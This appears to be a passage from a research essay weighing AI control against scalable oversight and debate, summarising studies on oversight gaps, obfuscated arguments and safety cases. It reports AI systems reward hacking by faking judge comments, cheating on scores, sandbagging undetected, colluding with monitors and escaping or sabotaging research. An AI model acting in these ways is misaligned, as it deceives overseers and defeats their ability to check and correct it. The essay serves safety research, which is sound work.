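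Shlegeris also pointed out that control can provide a warning by catching an AI in the act. He thought people could proceed carefully more easily if they were not also bargaining with an escaped AI that was becoming more powerful or attacking them with biological weapons. When another participant suggested that such an escape would make people much more cautious, Shlegeris agreed that they would be scared, but expected the pressure of an arms race to matter more. He may be right, but then companies under that pressure would probably be even less cautious after catching an AI that had done no harm, so control's warnings might not achieve much.

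The third objection is that control speeds up dangerous research as well as safety research. If developers can safely use AI they don't trust, they will use it to build superintelligence sooner. Suppose a company's AI workforce does the work of 1,000 researchers, 100 on safety and 900 on making its models more capable. If better control doubles the useful work of both groups, the company gains the equivalent of 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers, and the ratio stays at nine to one.

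How companies would divide this labour is uncertain. According to the introduction to Wiblin's interview with Cotra, recorded in October 2025, all the major companies planned to redirect AI labour to safety once AI started automating AI research, but none had committed to a particular share.

Greenblatt accepts part of the objection. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, he says that, for this reason, research that merely makes AIs more useful is less valuable than it looks. But he doesn't think that preventing AIs from escaping helps capability research much. He also warns that scheming AIs might want capability research to outpace safety research, and so hold back mainly on safety. In that case, control would restore the sabotaged safety work and add little to capability research. A participant in the later discussion replied that scheming AIs might instead fear a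 more powerful successor and sabotage capability research. No evidence shows which kind of research they would prefer to sabotage.

Shlegeris replied more generally that almost anything that gives AI developers more options is open to this objection, and he still thinks that letting them get more useful work from AI for a given level of risk is a good bet. The objection also applies to scalable oversight, because a method that helps people judge difficult alignment research would probably also help them judge difficult capability research, and so train AI to do it.

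### Agents that attempted unpublished research

Whether AI would produce slop on alignment research is partly an empirical question. Two studies from summer 2026 both gave research tasks to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, but got very different results.

For the first, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model has changed. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to run its own model, further credits for experiments, and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

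Both rejected the agents' work. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small, weak tests and never went back to look for a better approach. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent even half of its model budget.

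The papers were poor but not quite slop, because they didn't fool the agents' own reviewing tool, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to deceive. The agents reported negative results and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But they mostly responded to bad reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

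The human reviewers in this study had spent months on the same questions and already had their own answers. A developer judging a plan for aligning superintelligence would be in a much weaker position. The reviewers' rejections therefore show that agents can do bad research on open-ended questions, as Wentworth expects, but they don't show that the research would get past people who don't know the answer.

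The study is also small, and its two questions can't show how quickly agents are improving. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw much the same failures, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. The team had planned to test stronger models next. The human reviewers knew they were reading AI work and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

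### Agents that fixed measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave their agents ten faults to reduce in a small open model, all of which public tests already score clearly. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents saw one another's results but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

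On each test, a new method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests, which makes it hard to do well while neglecting one of them. Scores of 64 per cent on one test and 4 per cent on another would give a mean of 16 per cent, and a zero on the second would give a mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

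The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The results largely held up in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The test favored the agents, because they could learn from each score and try again while the researchers got one attempt, and because the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

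Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, the early version reached 65 per cent on their measure of alignment. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The measure covers only the ten faults, so it doesn't show that the early version was nearly as well aligned overall.

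Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in case chance gave it a higher score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### From measurable failures to problems that are hard to verify

Opus 4.8 did well on one kind of research and badly on the other, as Wentworth would predict. A reader asked him whether solving old puzzles in physics or biology would show that AIs could produce more than slop. He replied that the same AIs could make real breakthroughs where people can check the results and still produce slop on alignment. Where checking is hard, reviewers have predictable biases, and training rewards work that appeals to those biases.

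But the two studies differ in other ways. Chen's agents got a reliable score after every attempt, while Kirgis's got only the opinions of AI reviewers. The tasks also differed in length and difficulty, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the problem being hard to verify.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that success can carry over from one measure to another. The improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one test for a fault, but it carried over to a test they had not seen when they worked on several different ones. A developer might hope that training on enough different measures would eventually produce real progress on problems that nobody can measure.

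But the unseen tests were still tests that people already trusted. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer who has no way to judge a task can't directly check whether good performance carries over to it. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They chose their ten faults partly because pre-set tests, rather than human judgement, would decide whether a method worked. They also warn that new or rare failures may have no tests, which would leave the agents without a test score to improve.

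Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that only experts can judge, or completed research too recent for the model to have learned the results. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is close to the second idea. If future agents did well on many such questions, Wentworth's claim that early AI will mostly produce slop on hard problems would become less plausible. To test whether people would believe the slop, researchers would also have to give the agents' work to reviewers who didn't know the answers and count how often they accepted work that the experts rejected.

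## Whether scalable oversight does better on the harder problem

Wentworth's objection to control favours scalable oversight only if scalable oversight can supervise systems far more capable than their judges. If it can't, neither agenda works for superintelligence, and the objection is no reason to move effort from one to the other. Debate is a good test case because theorists have worked out in some detail how a weak judge could use it to supervise much stronger systems.

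### The steps of a debate

In descriptions of debate, Alice is usually the AI system that answers the question and Bob is its opponent. If the rules are good, Alice can keep winning only by answering correctly, so people get a system that answers truthfully even when they could not have checked its answers.

The judge can't follow the whole argument, so the debaters have to narrow it down. In the recursive version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, Alice supports her answer with several smaller claims. Bob picks the one he thinks is false, and Alice supports that claim with even smaller ones, until they reach one the judge can check alone. If every claim rests on ten others, three rounds lead from the original answer to one of 1,000 small claims, and the judge checks only that one.

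*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a company's software. One debater, Bob, claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The other, Alice, traces through the function to defend it, and Bob disputes a step that relies on a library, a package of existing code. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to find out which version the company runs, and doesn't have to understand the rest of the code.

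The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power can settle problems much too complex for it to solve. The proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, so Bob may fail to find a flaw that he could otherwise have shown to the judge.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. There is some reason to expect this, since every part of a liar's argument has to hold up, while an honest opponent needs to find only one part that fails. But the honest side loses this advantage if it can't find the flaw.

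For example, a computer can quickly establish that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, but finding its factors may take longer than anyone could wait. Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime, and splits this into a million smaller claims, each stating that no factor lies within a certain range. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, but if only one range contains a factor, he has a one-in-a-million chance of picking it.

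Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Alice may not know where the flaw is either. In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test, but a long argument that a new AI system is safe might have no such shortcut. The judge can't reject every such argument, because a correct argument with hundreds of difficult steps would look much the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, which makes them more worrying than a purely theoretical problem.

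One earlier fix requires Alice to write out her entire argument in a form that people can judge, so an honest debater can win without enormous computing power. But in the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but change the debaters' jobs. Alice, the prover, still breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

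Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If it contains one that neither of them can locate, he can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably identify any of those probabilities as unreasonable.

The paper proves two things about this game:

- **Soundness:** an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is obfuscated, with computing effort comparable to hers.
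- **Completeness:** an honest Alice can win against any dishonest Bob, provided she can break her answer into claims that the debaters can settle and the resulting argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't change the probability of its conclusion much. Suppose an argument needs all of 100 independent claims to be true. If Bob lowers the probability of each claim from 100 to 99 per cent, the probability that the conclusion holds falls to about 37 per cent. If the argument needed only any 60 of the 100 claims, that probability would barely change. An honest Alice has to find a stable argument.

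Some true answers may have no stable argument that Alice can find. The protocol rejects them because it can't distinguish them from false answers with equally unstable arguments. This makes debate less useful but not less safe. The loss could still be serious if the correct plan for aligning a superintelligence depended on an unstable argument.

An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one claim is true given others. The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each claim on its own.

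Besides stability, the theorem assumes that the right answer, whichever it is, has a supporting argument that somebody could check within a limited time by consulting human judgement. The proof treats that judgement as the standard of truth, so it doesn't protect against human errors about the small claims. It also assumes that the debaters already play close to their best strategies, and doesn't show that training would produce such debaters.

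Still, the judge does not have to be nearly as capable as the debaters, which is what makes debate a candidate for supervising superintelligence.

### Measuring the gap between overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system grows more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side, the "Houdini", tries to defeat oversight and the other, the "Guard", tries to stop the Houdini.

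They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The Guard wins 50 per cent of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9 per cent of the time when it is 400 points behind. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap in general ratings means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

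Engels and colleagues fitted curves relating general ability to skill at particular games, because one doesn't translate directly into the other. The curves allowed for models too weak to play at all and for games in which extra ability eventually stops helping. They then used the curves to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do against a Houdini 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
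|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help identify the player secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guessed at random would be right 50 per cent of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. All of these success rates are too low to reassure anyone who planned to rely on the method.

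For debate, the trends as models become more capable are more encouraging than the success rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues saw similar patterns on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, ability made little difference to either side. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did, mostly because stronger attackers wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

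### What the rates imply for a chain of overseers

A chain of overseers resembles the handovers between AI generations in Wentworth's model, in that every step has to succeed, and shorter steps are easier but more numerous. Engels and colleagues' formula shows how these effects balance. For example, an attacker might be 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, in a game where the overseer would have a 400-point advantage if the two were equally able, and where general ability converts fully into skill. Direct oversight then succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each step has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 25 per cent. With four steps of 200 points, each has a 76 per cent chance, and the chance that all succeed rises to 33 per cent. With eight steps, it falls to about 27 per cent.

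A chain can therefore more than triple the chance of success and still fail two times in three. If equally able attackers have the advantage instead, a single step does best, because each extra step adds another chance to fail. The rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game, so a longer chain would not raise them.

The risk also accumulates over repeated rounds of oversight. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of permanent failure and a developer needs a new round every six months, the chance of avoiding failure for seven years is about half.

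These figures are rough because they come from the fitted lines rather than from counting games at that gap. In the Backdoor Code games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers won not much more than half the time against the weakest guards. That is hard to reconcile with a 10 per cent success rate for guards unless the lines extend well beyond the data. The attackers were also following instructions to misbehave. Finally, the calculation treats the steps as independent, although a schemer that got through one step might sabotage the next.

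The low rates also aren't a reason to prefer control. In Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames, the guard tries to catch or stop a deceiver, which is closer to control than to training a model on hard questions. Engels and colleagues based Backdoor Code on Redwood's first control paper. A real control plan would include measures that these games mostly leave out, such as restricted access, but a weak monitor would still have the same difficulty with a much stronger model.

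### Early experiments

Early debate experiments worked best when the judge lacked information. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about long texts. In later tests, debate helped when the debaters could see the text and the judges could not. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves in this setting, and the judge's accuracy improved. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, cautions that an earlier comparison was too favourable to debate. Its AI judge believed a lone AI adviser about 90 per cent of the time, so debate was compared with an unusually bad alternative.

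*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that gains from debate were smaller or absent when the judge could see everything. Some of the early benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages. People judging a superhuman plan might have every page and still not understand it, so they would need help with the reasoning itself.

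Since the promising early experiment with GPT-4, researchers have tried to explain why a student can outperform its teacher in weak-to-strong generalization. *DC-W2S* (2026), which applies the method to biology, attributes this to the stronger model's better internal representations. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues also got the effect when they kept those representations fixed and trained only a simple readout. The weak labels seem to direct the student toward knowledge it already has. That would be useful with a superintelligence, which might already know whether a plan is safe. But if the human labels contain consistent mistakes, the model could instead learn to predict what people would say, and people who share the mistakes might not notice.

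### Training with debate in 2026

The strongest positive result from 2026 comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In the main comparison, they used the correct answers only to measure the effect of training.

Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's, and was doing so in about 90 per cent of cases by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

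Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play both solver and critic, with the critic receiving whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge remained about as accurate as before for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability probably matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, since a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

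The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote so much that it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will probably teach the models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

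A judge weakened further, by having to answer without reasoning first, was easy to fool. Critics invented quotations from the solver and falsely accused it of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the solver also resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker AI judge recognise correct answers to coding and logic problems, without training any of the models. Debate did better than one-sided advice for three of the five model pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong answers about 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique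 provided nearly all the benefit, and further replies added nothing measurable.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. If the rule holds, it has mixed implications for overseeing superintelligence. A superhuman critic would surely be better than a person at recognising wrong answers, but the person might be unable to check objections that only such a critic could raise.

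Debate may also be the wrong format for the judges who need the most help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together and a judge evaluates the result. With the weakest judge, this method did 6.3 per cent better than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. Cooperation would also make it easier for the advisers to collude, which matters if they might be scheming.

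### People as the final judges

Even a long chain of AI overseers has to start from human judgement, and people can be wrong or easy to persuade. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single AI adviser, assigned the true or the false side, did not improve accuracy.

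Debate helped, but the judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time on questions with two options. Carro and colleagues got better results by giving more weight to confident judges. In a larger pool that included judges from their group experiments, accuracy after a debate was 61.3 per cent overall and 74 per cent among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Groups whose members' votes counted in proportion to their confidence reached 65.3 per cent. A developer could train on only the most confident judgements, but this might leave out the difficult questions that matter most.

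AI judges would be much cheaper, but debate did not reliably help them. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Both were judging Claude Opus 4.5, so the result is a reason for caution about any plan in which older models oversee newer ones.

Rhetoric can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants judge debates about detective stories in which one side used a persuasive technique, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

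No single technique had a statistically clear effect, and Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had already swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may matter less than their figure suggests. But a system that learned from a very large number of verdicts might find techniques that work much better than any listed by researchers.

Researchers could probably reduce this limit a good deal by comparing formats, training judges, combining votes and measuring which mistakes people make most often. They probably can't remove it, because training will tend to find whatever errors judges still make. A mistake that all judges share is especially dangerous because adding more judges won't correct it.

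### Questions without an answer key

The 2026 experiments used questions with known answers because researchers needed those answers to measure whether debate helped. Kenton and colleagues regard transfer to questions without known answers as the most important open problem. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that models will become compelling faster than accurate on hard-to-verify questions.

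Researchers can narrow this gap by testing scalable oversight on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for automated research. Success in many fields would be a reason to expect success in others. But no experts already know how to align a superintelligence, so even with more research, people would at some point have to trust the method on a question where they couldn't test it.

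The theory of debate doesn't remove this problem either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee applies when a checkable argument exists, and nobody knows whether one exists for a question such as how much an experiment on weak models reveals about a much stronger one. People might disagree about the small claims the argument rests on as well as its conclusion.

### Models that hold back in training

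Debate training can reward good answers only if the model produces some. A scheming model might deliberately do poor work on alignment, so that training has nothing better to reinforce. If such a model wrote a useful safety analysis once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

The critic is supposed to expose poor work, but it may be a copy of the same model, with the same reason to hold back. Using rewards to set the copies against each other does little good if both would give up reward for a longer-term aim.

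Kenton and colleagues ran a related but much easier test. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and in some runs they also told the critic to mislead the judge. Training overrode the solver's instructions, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. But the critics told to mislead the judge kept inventing errors in correct solutions. If a solver sometimes disobeys an instruction to answer wrongly, training can reward its correct answers, but a competent schemer could avoid giving any. Kenton and colleagues describe the test as mild and leave models with learned misalignment to future work.

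Researchers could make it harder for a model to deliberately underperform by training it on examples of good work, or by checking whether it does suspiciously worse than similar models. These checks are most promising while people still know roughly what a model should be able to do. They wouldn't know this for a superintelligence, and OpenAI has already reported that Astra could underperform without being detected. Deliberate underperformance looks more open to research than the lack of known correct answers, but improving human judging alone won't solve it.

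### What each agenda offers for superintelligence

Redwood Research writes that its approach to control "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". So control can help with superintelligence only indirectly, by making it safer to use earlier systems for safety research.

Scalable oversight might help directly, by training a superintelligence to give answers that people can rely on. The support for this is a theorem with demanding assumptions and some modest gains on maths, code and quiz questions. That makes it a reasonable research bet for someone who shares Wentworth's view of where the danger lies, but does not justify building a superintelligence on the expectation that the method will be ready.

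A developer can also plan around control's limit by refusing to run systems that its safeguards can't contain, provided it can still tell which systems those are. Scalable oversight could fail without the developer noticing. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, its rewards kept rising as its answers got worse, and they could see the decline because they had the correct answers. People supervising a superintelligence on open questions would see only the rewards, because they would have no correct answers to check against.

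## Whether the two agendas complement each other

Neither control nor scalable oversight is ready for a superintelligence. A common response is that developers should pursue both because the two complement each other. That could mean that each catches failures the other misses, or that the same research helps both because they share methods. It could also mean that each makes the other more valuable, for example because control makes it safer to use AIs as researchers and scalable oversight then helps people judge their work. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and none of them determines how to divide a budget.

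### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's plan relies mainly on the idea that the agendas cover different failures. Shah and colleagues put amplified oversight, their name for scalable oversight, in a first line of defence that tries to produce an aligned model. Amplified oversight aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. The developer trains the model on this feedback and looks for unusual situations in which the model might otherwise behave badly.

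The second line of defense is control, which treats the model as an insider the company cannot trust. Amplified oversight would take too many resources to apply to every action, so control would use it as the top tier of a monitoring hierarchy, to judge the cases that less resource-intensive AI monitors flag as most suspicious or unclear.

Feedback during training should produce good behaviour in the average case, but it can miss rare failures. A model might behave well until it sees strong evidence that it is no longer in training, or misbehave only in a few odd contexts. Monitoring continues after training, so it might catch these failures, and to this extent the two agendas cover different failures.

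Both agendas can also miss a model's sincere mistakes. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend, though they use "knowingly" very broadly. Amplified oversight tries to bring out what the model knows. If a model sincerely believes a false theory about how its successor will behave, a second copy arguing against it would probably believe the theory too, and a monitor would find nothing suspicious. Shah and colleagues leave such mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, which they expect to keep severe harm unlikely. That is reasonable for an AI running a power grid, but less reassuring for Wentworth's slop, which developers can't safely test.

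The plan still stood in July 2026, when Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, called the 2025 paper the best place to read their team's overall vision. By then, Google DeepMind had added a roadmap for control. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the company still treats alignment as a key component and acknowledges that developers may never fully solve it. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe the aim as securing internal systems against "imperfectly aligned AI".

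The balance of the work has changed more than the plan. Google has built monitoring into the AI agents it uses internally, while most of the safety team's recent experiments on debate were still unpublished in July. The team has also begun to work on aligning current Gemini models, which it used to avoid partly because those models seemed a poor guide to future risks. So the second line, monitoring, is already in use, and within the first line scalable oversight now competes with the work on current Gemini models.

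### The safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues specify more precisely what each agenda would have to supply. They sketch an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage that research. Developers would train the agent through debate and run it in a data centre with no outside connection. Each run might last 12 hours, replace one or two weeks of human work, and end with something like a research paper. Developers would reset the data centre after each run. A second copy of the system could discuss ideas with staff but could not run code.

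The argument rests on four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays the game this well makes errors in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because training through debate continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Nobody can yet show that a model has learned to play the debate game well, because it may be deliberately underperforming in training. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but they are optimistic, partly because the problem is better defined than scheming. Developers would only have to show that the model isn't giving up much reward.

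The argument that good play leads to correct answers rests on comparing debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each. Debate should reach the same result with far less work. But even the full process could go wrong. A debater might use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who saw one part at a time wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this. A researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may also be hard to defend through step-by-step argument.

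The claim that errors can't add up depends on containment. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as a skilled saboteur could cause, and argue that the agent can't make enough errors in one run to ruin the research. They say this gives the argument a "control" flavour, and that it is debatable whether the whole case counts as alignment, control or a combination.

Debate can have a much higher error rate if the deployment tolerates errors. Suppose a run involves 10,000 actions, errors are independent, and the developer will accept about a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If one bad action is enough for a disaster, the error rate has to be about one in a million. If containment, through isolation and checks on the final paper, means that a saboteur needs 200 bad actions, the error rate can be about 1.7 per cent, roughly 17,000 times higher. Containment alone isn't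 enough, though, because an agent that erred 30 per cent of the time would take about 3,000 bad actions per run.

A schemer's errors would not be independent, and it could concentrate them in one run. Over 100 runs, an average error rate of 1.7 per cent allows 17,000 errors, more than enough to fill a run. The developer therefore has to keep the rate down within every run by continuing to train the agent as it works. The developer also has to stop the agent from interfering with the training or the resets, which is a control problem.

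The case does not extend to high-stakes settings because it requires a deployment that tolerates errors. Continued training cannot undo an irreversible act, and a model that only pretended to be aligned during training could act on its first real opportunity. Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to screen the agent's actions before it takes them, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem. They see a more immediate use in running early systems under careful conditions to do alignment research.

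They also don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for alignment more generally, because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. In established safety engineering, a safety case helps people find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which includes the conditions of use and training that continues during deployment. But of the three harms the sketch lists, it works through only sabotaged research, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre for separate arguments.

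### How far the methods overlap

Redwood Research thinks control could use many scalable oversight techniques, as long as they work on models that collude. Ordinary debate doesn't test this, because each debater may try to trick the judge but the other has a reason to expose it. For control, the judge's verdict has to be reliable even when the debaters collude to make the judge choose a wrong answer. A debate method that raises a judge's accuracy by 10 points when the debaters compete might not help, or might do harm, if they collude.

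Shah and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI judges. A developer can use its previous model, which it believes to be aligned, to judge the next one. This makes sense in the first line of defence, which relies on alignment having worked, but less sense in the second, which assumes that alignment may have failed, perhaps for the judge as well.

A single report may be enough to expose a plot, so a colluding monitor has to ignore nearly every bad action, which helps the developer. If a plan takes ten bad actions and the monitor has a 50 per cent chance of ignoring each one, all ten go unreported only about once in 1,000 tries. With a 95 per cent chance, all ten go unreported about 60 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors on realistic examples of misbehaviour, although a monitor that recognises the tests could pass them and still collude.

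Some findings help both agendas without adaptation. Shah and Farquhar report that people checking facts did much better when an AI gave them evidence, but that adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. Someone reviewing an action that a monitor has flagged probably runs the same risk. Shah and Farquhar's team has also developed a training method that removes a model's incentive to cheat over several steps, even when its overseer couldn't detect the cheating. The method came out of work on scalable oversight but, like control, doesn't depend on spotting every bad act.

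Scalable oversight overlaps with only part of control. Redwood calls it a misconception that control is just oversight that can withstand scheming, since developers also need fast monitoring, security and limits on what a model can do. Much of that work wouldn't show developers how to train a superhuman system. Redwood expects better scalable oversight to help considerably with misalignment that doesn't involve scheming, but to only slightly reduce the chance that a model schemes.

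### Protecting AI labour and judging its work

The claim that each agenda makes the other more valuable is strongest for automated safety research. Suppose a company's AI can complete 100 research projects a month, control makes it safe to run 50 of them, and reviewers can reliably judge 10 per cent of the results. The company then gets five usable projects. It would get ten if better control let it run all 100, or if better oversight let reviewers judge 20 per cent. With both improvements, it would get 20. If reviewers could judge none of the work, running more projects would produce no usable research, although control would still help prevent escapes.

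That calculation assumes reviewers can keep up. If they can judge only five projects a month, using control to make another 50 safe adds nothing until reviewing gets faster. The agendas would still complement each other, but all additional funding should go to oversight.

The dependence can also become circular. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports several arguments against a Google DeepMind safety case, including the objection that if AI writes the code for monitors, evaluators and logging systems, an AI system can attack oversight itself, so oversight is no longer an independent safeguard. Control would protect the AI labour that builds the monitors, and those monitors would supply the evidence that control was working.

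People could break the circle by checking the monitors themselves, perhaps with the help of scalable oversight. But according to the same objection, they might not do it well, for reasons such as time pressure, too many alerts and a tendency to trust automated systems. Its examples are the CrowdStrike outage and costly failures at Knight Capital and Société Générale, where oversight broke down without an exceptionally cunning insider. So companies need some checks that people can understand without AI help, even if AI could build more capable ones.

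### How both lines could fail together

Using two defences together helps much less if the same cause defeats both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, illustrates the extreme case with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they always fail in the same conditions.

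Reality probably lies in between, but even a modest common cause can make it much more likely that both defences fail together. Suppose two defences each fail 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time. If half of each defence's failures come from one shared cause, both fail about 5.3 per cent of the time, even though each still fails 10 per cent of the time.

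Dung and Mai therefore argue that research should often favour a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails when they do. They examine seven conditions that might cause alignment methods, including debate, to fail. They leave out control to keep the analysis focused, but say it is a promising addition because it differs from the methods they cover. The table's debate column gives their tentative view. The control column covers the same conditions, but is inferred from the limits that Redwood and others acknowledge, not taken from Dung and Mai.

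| Condition | Debate | AI control |
|---|---|---|
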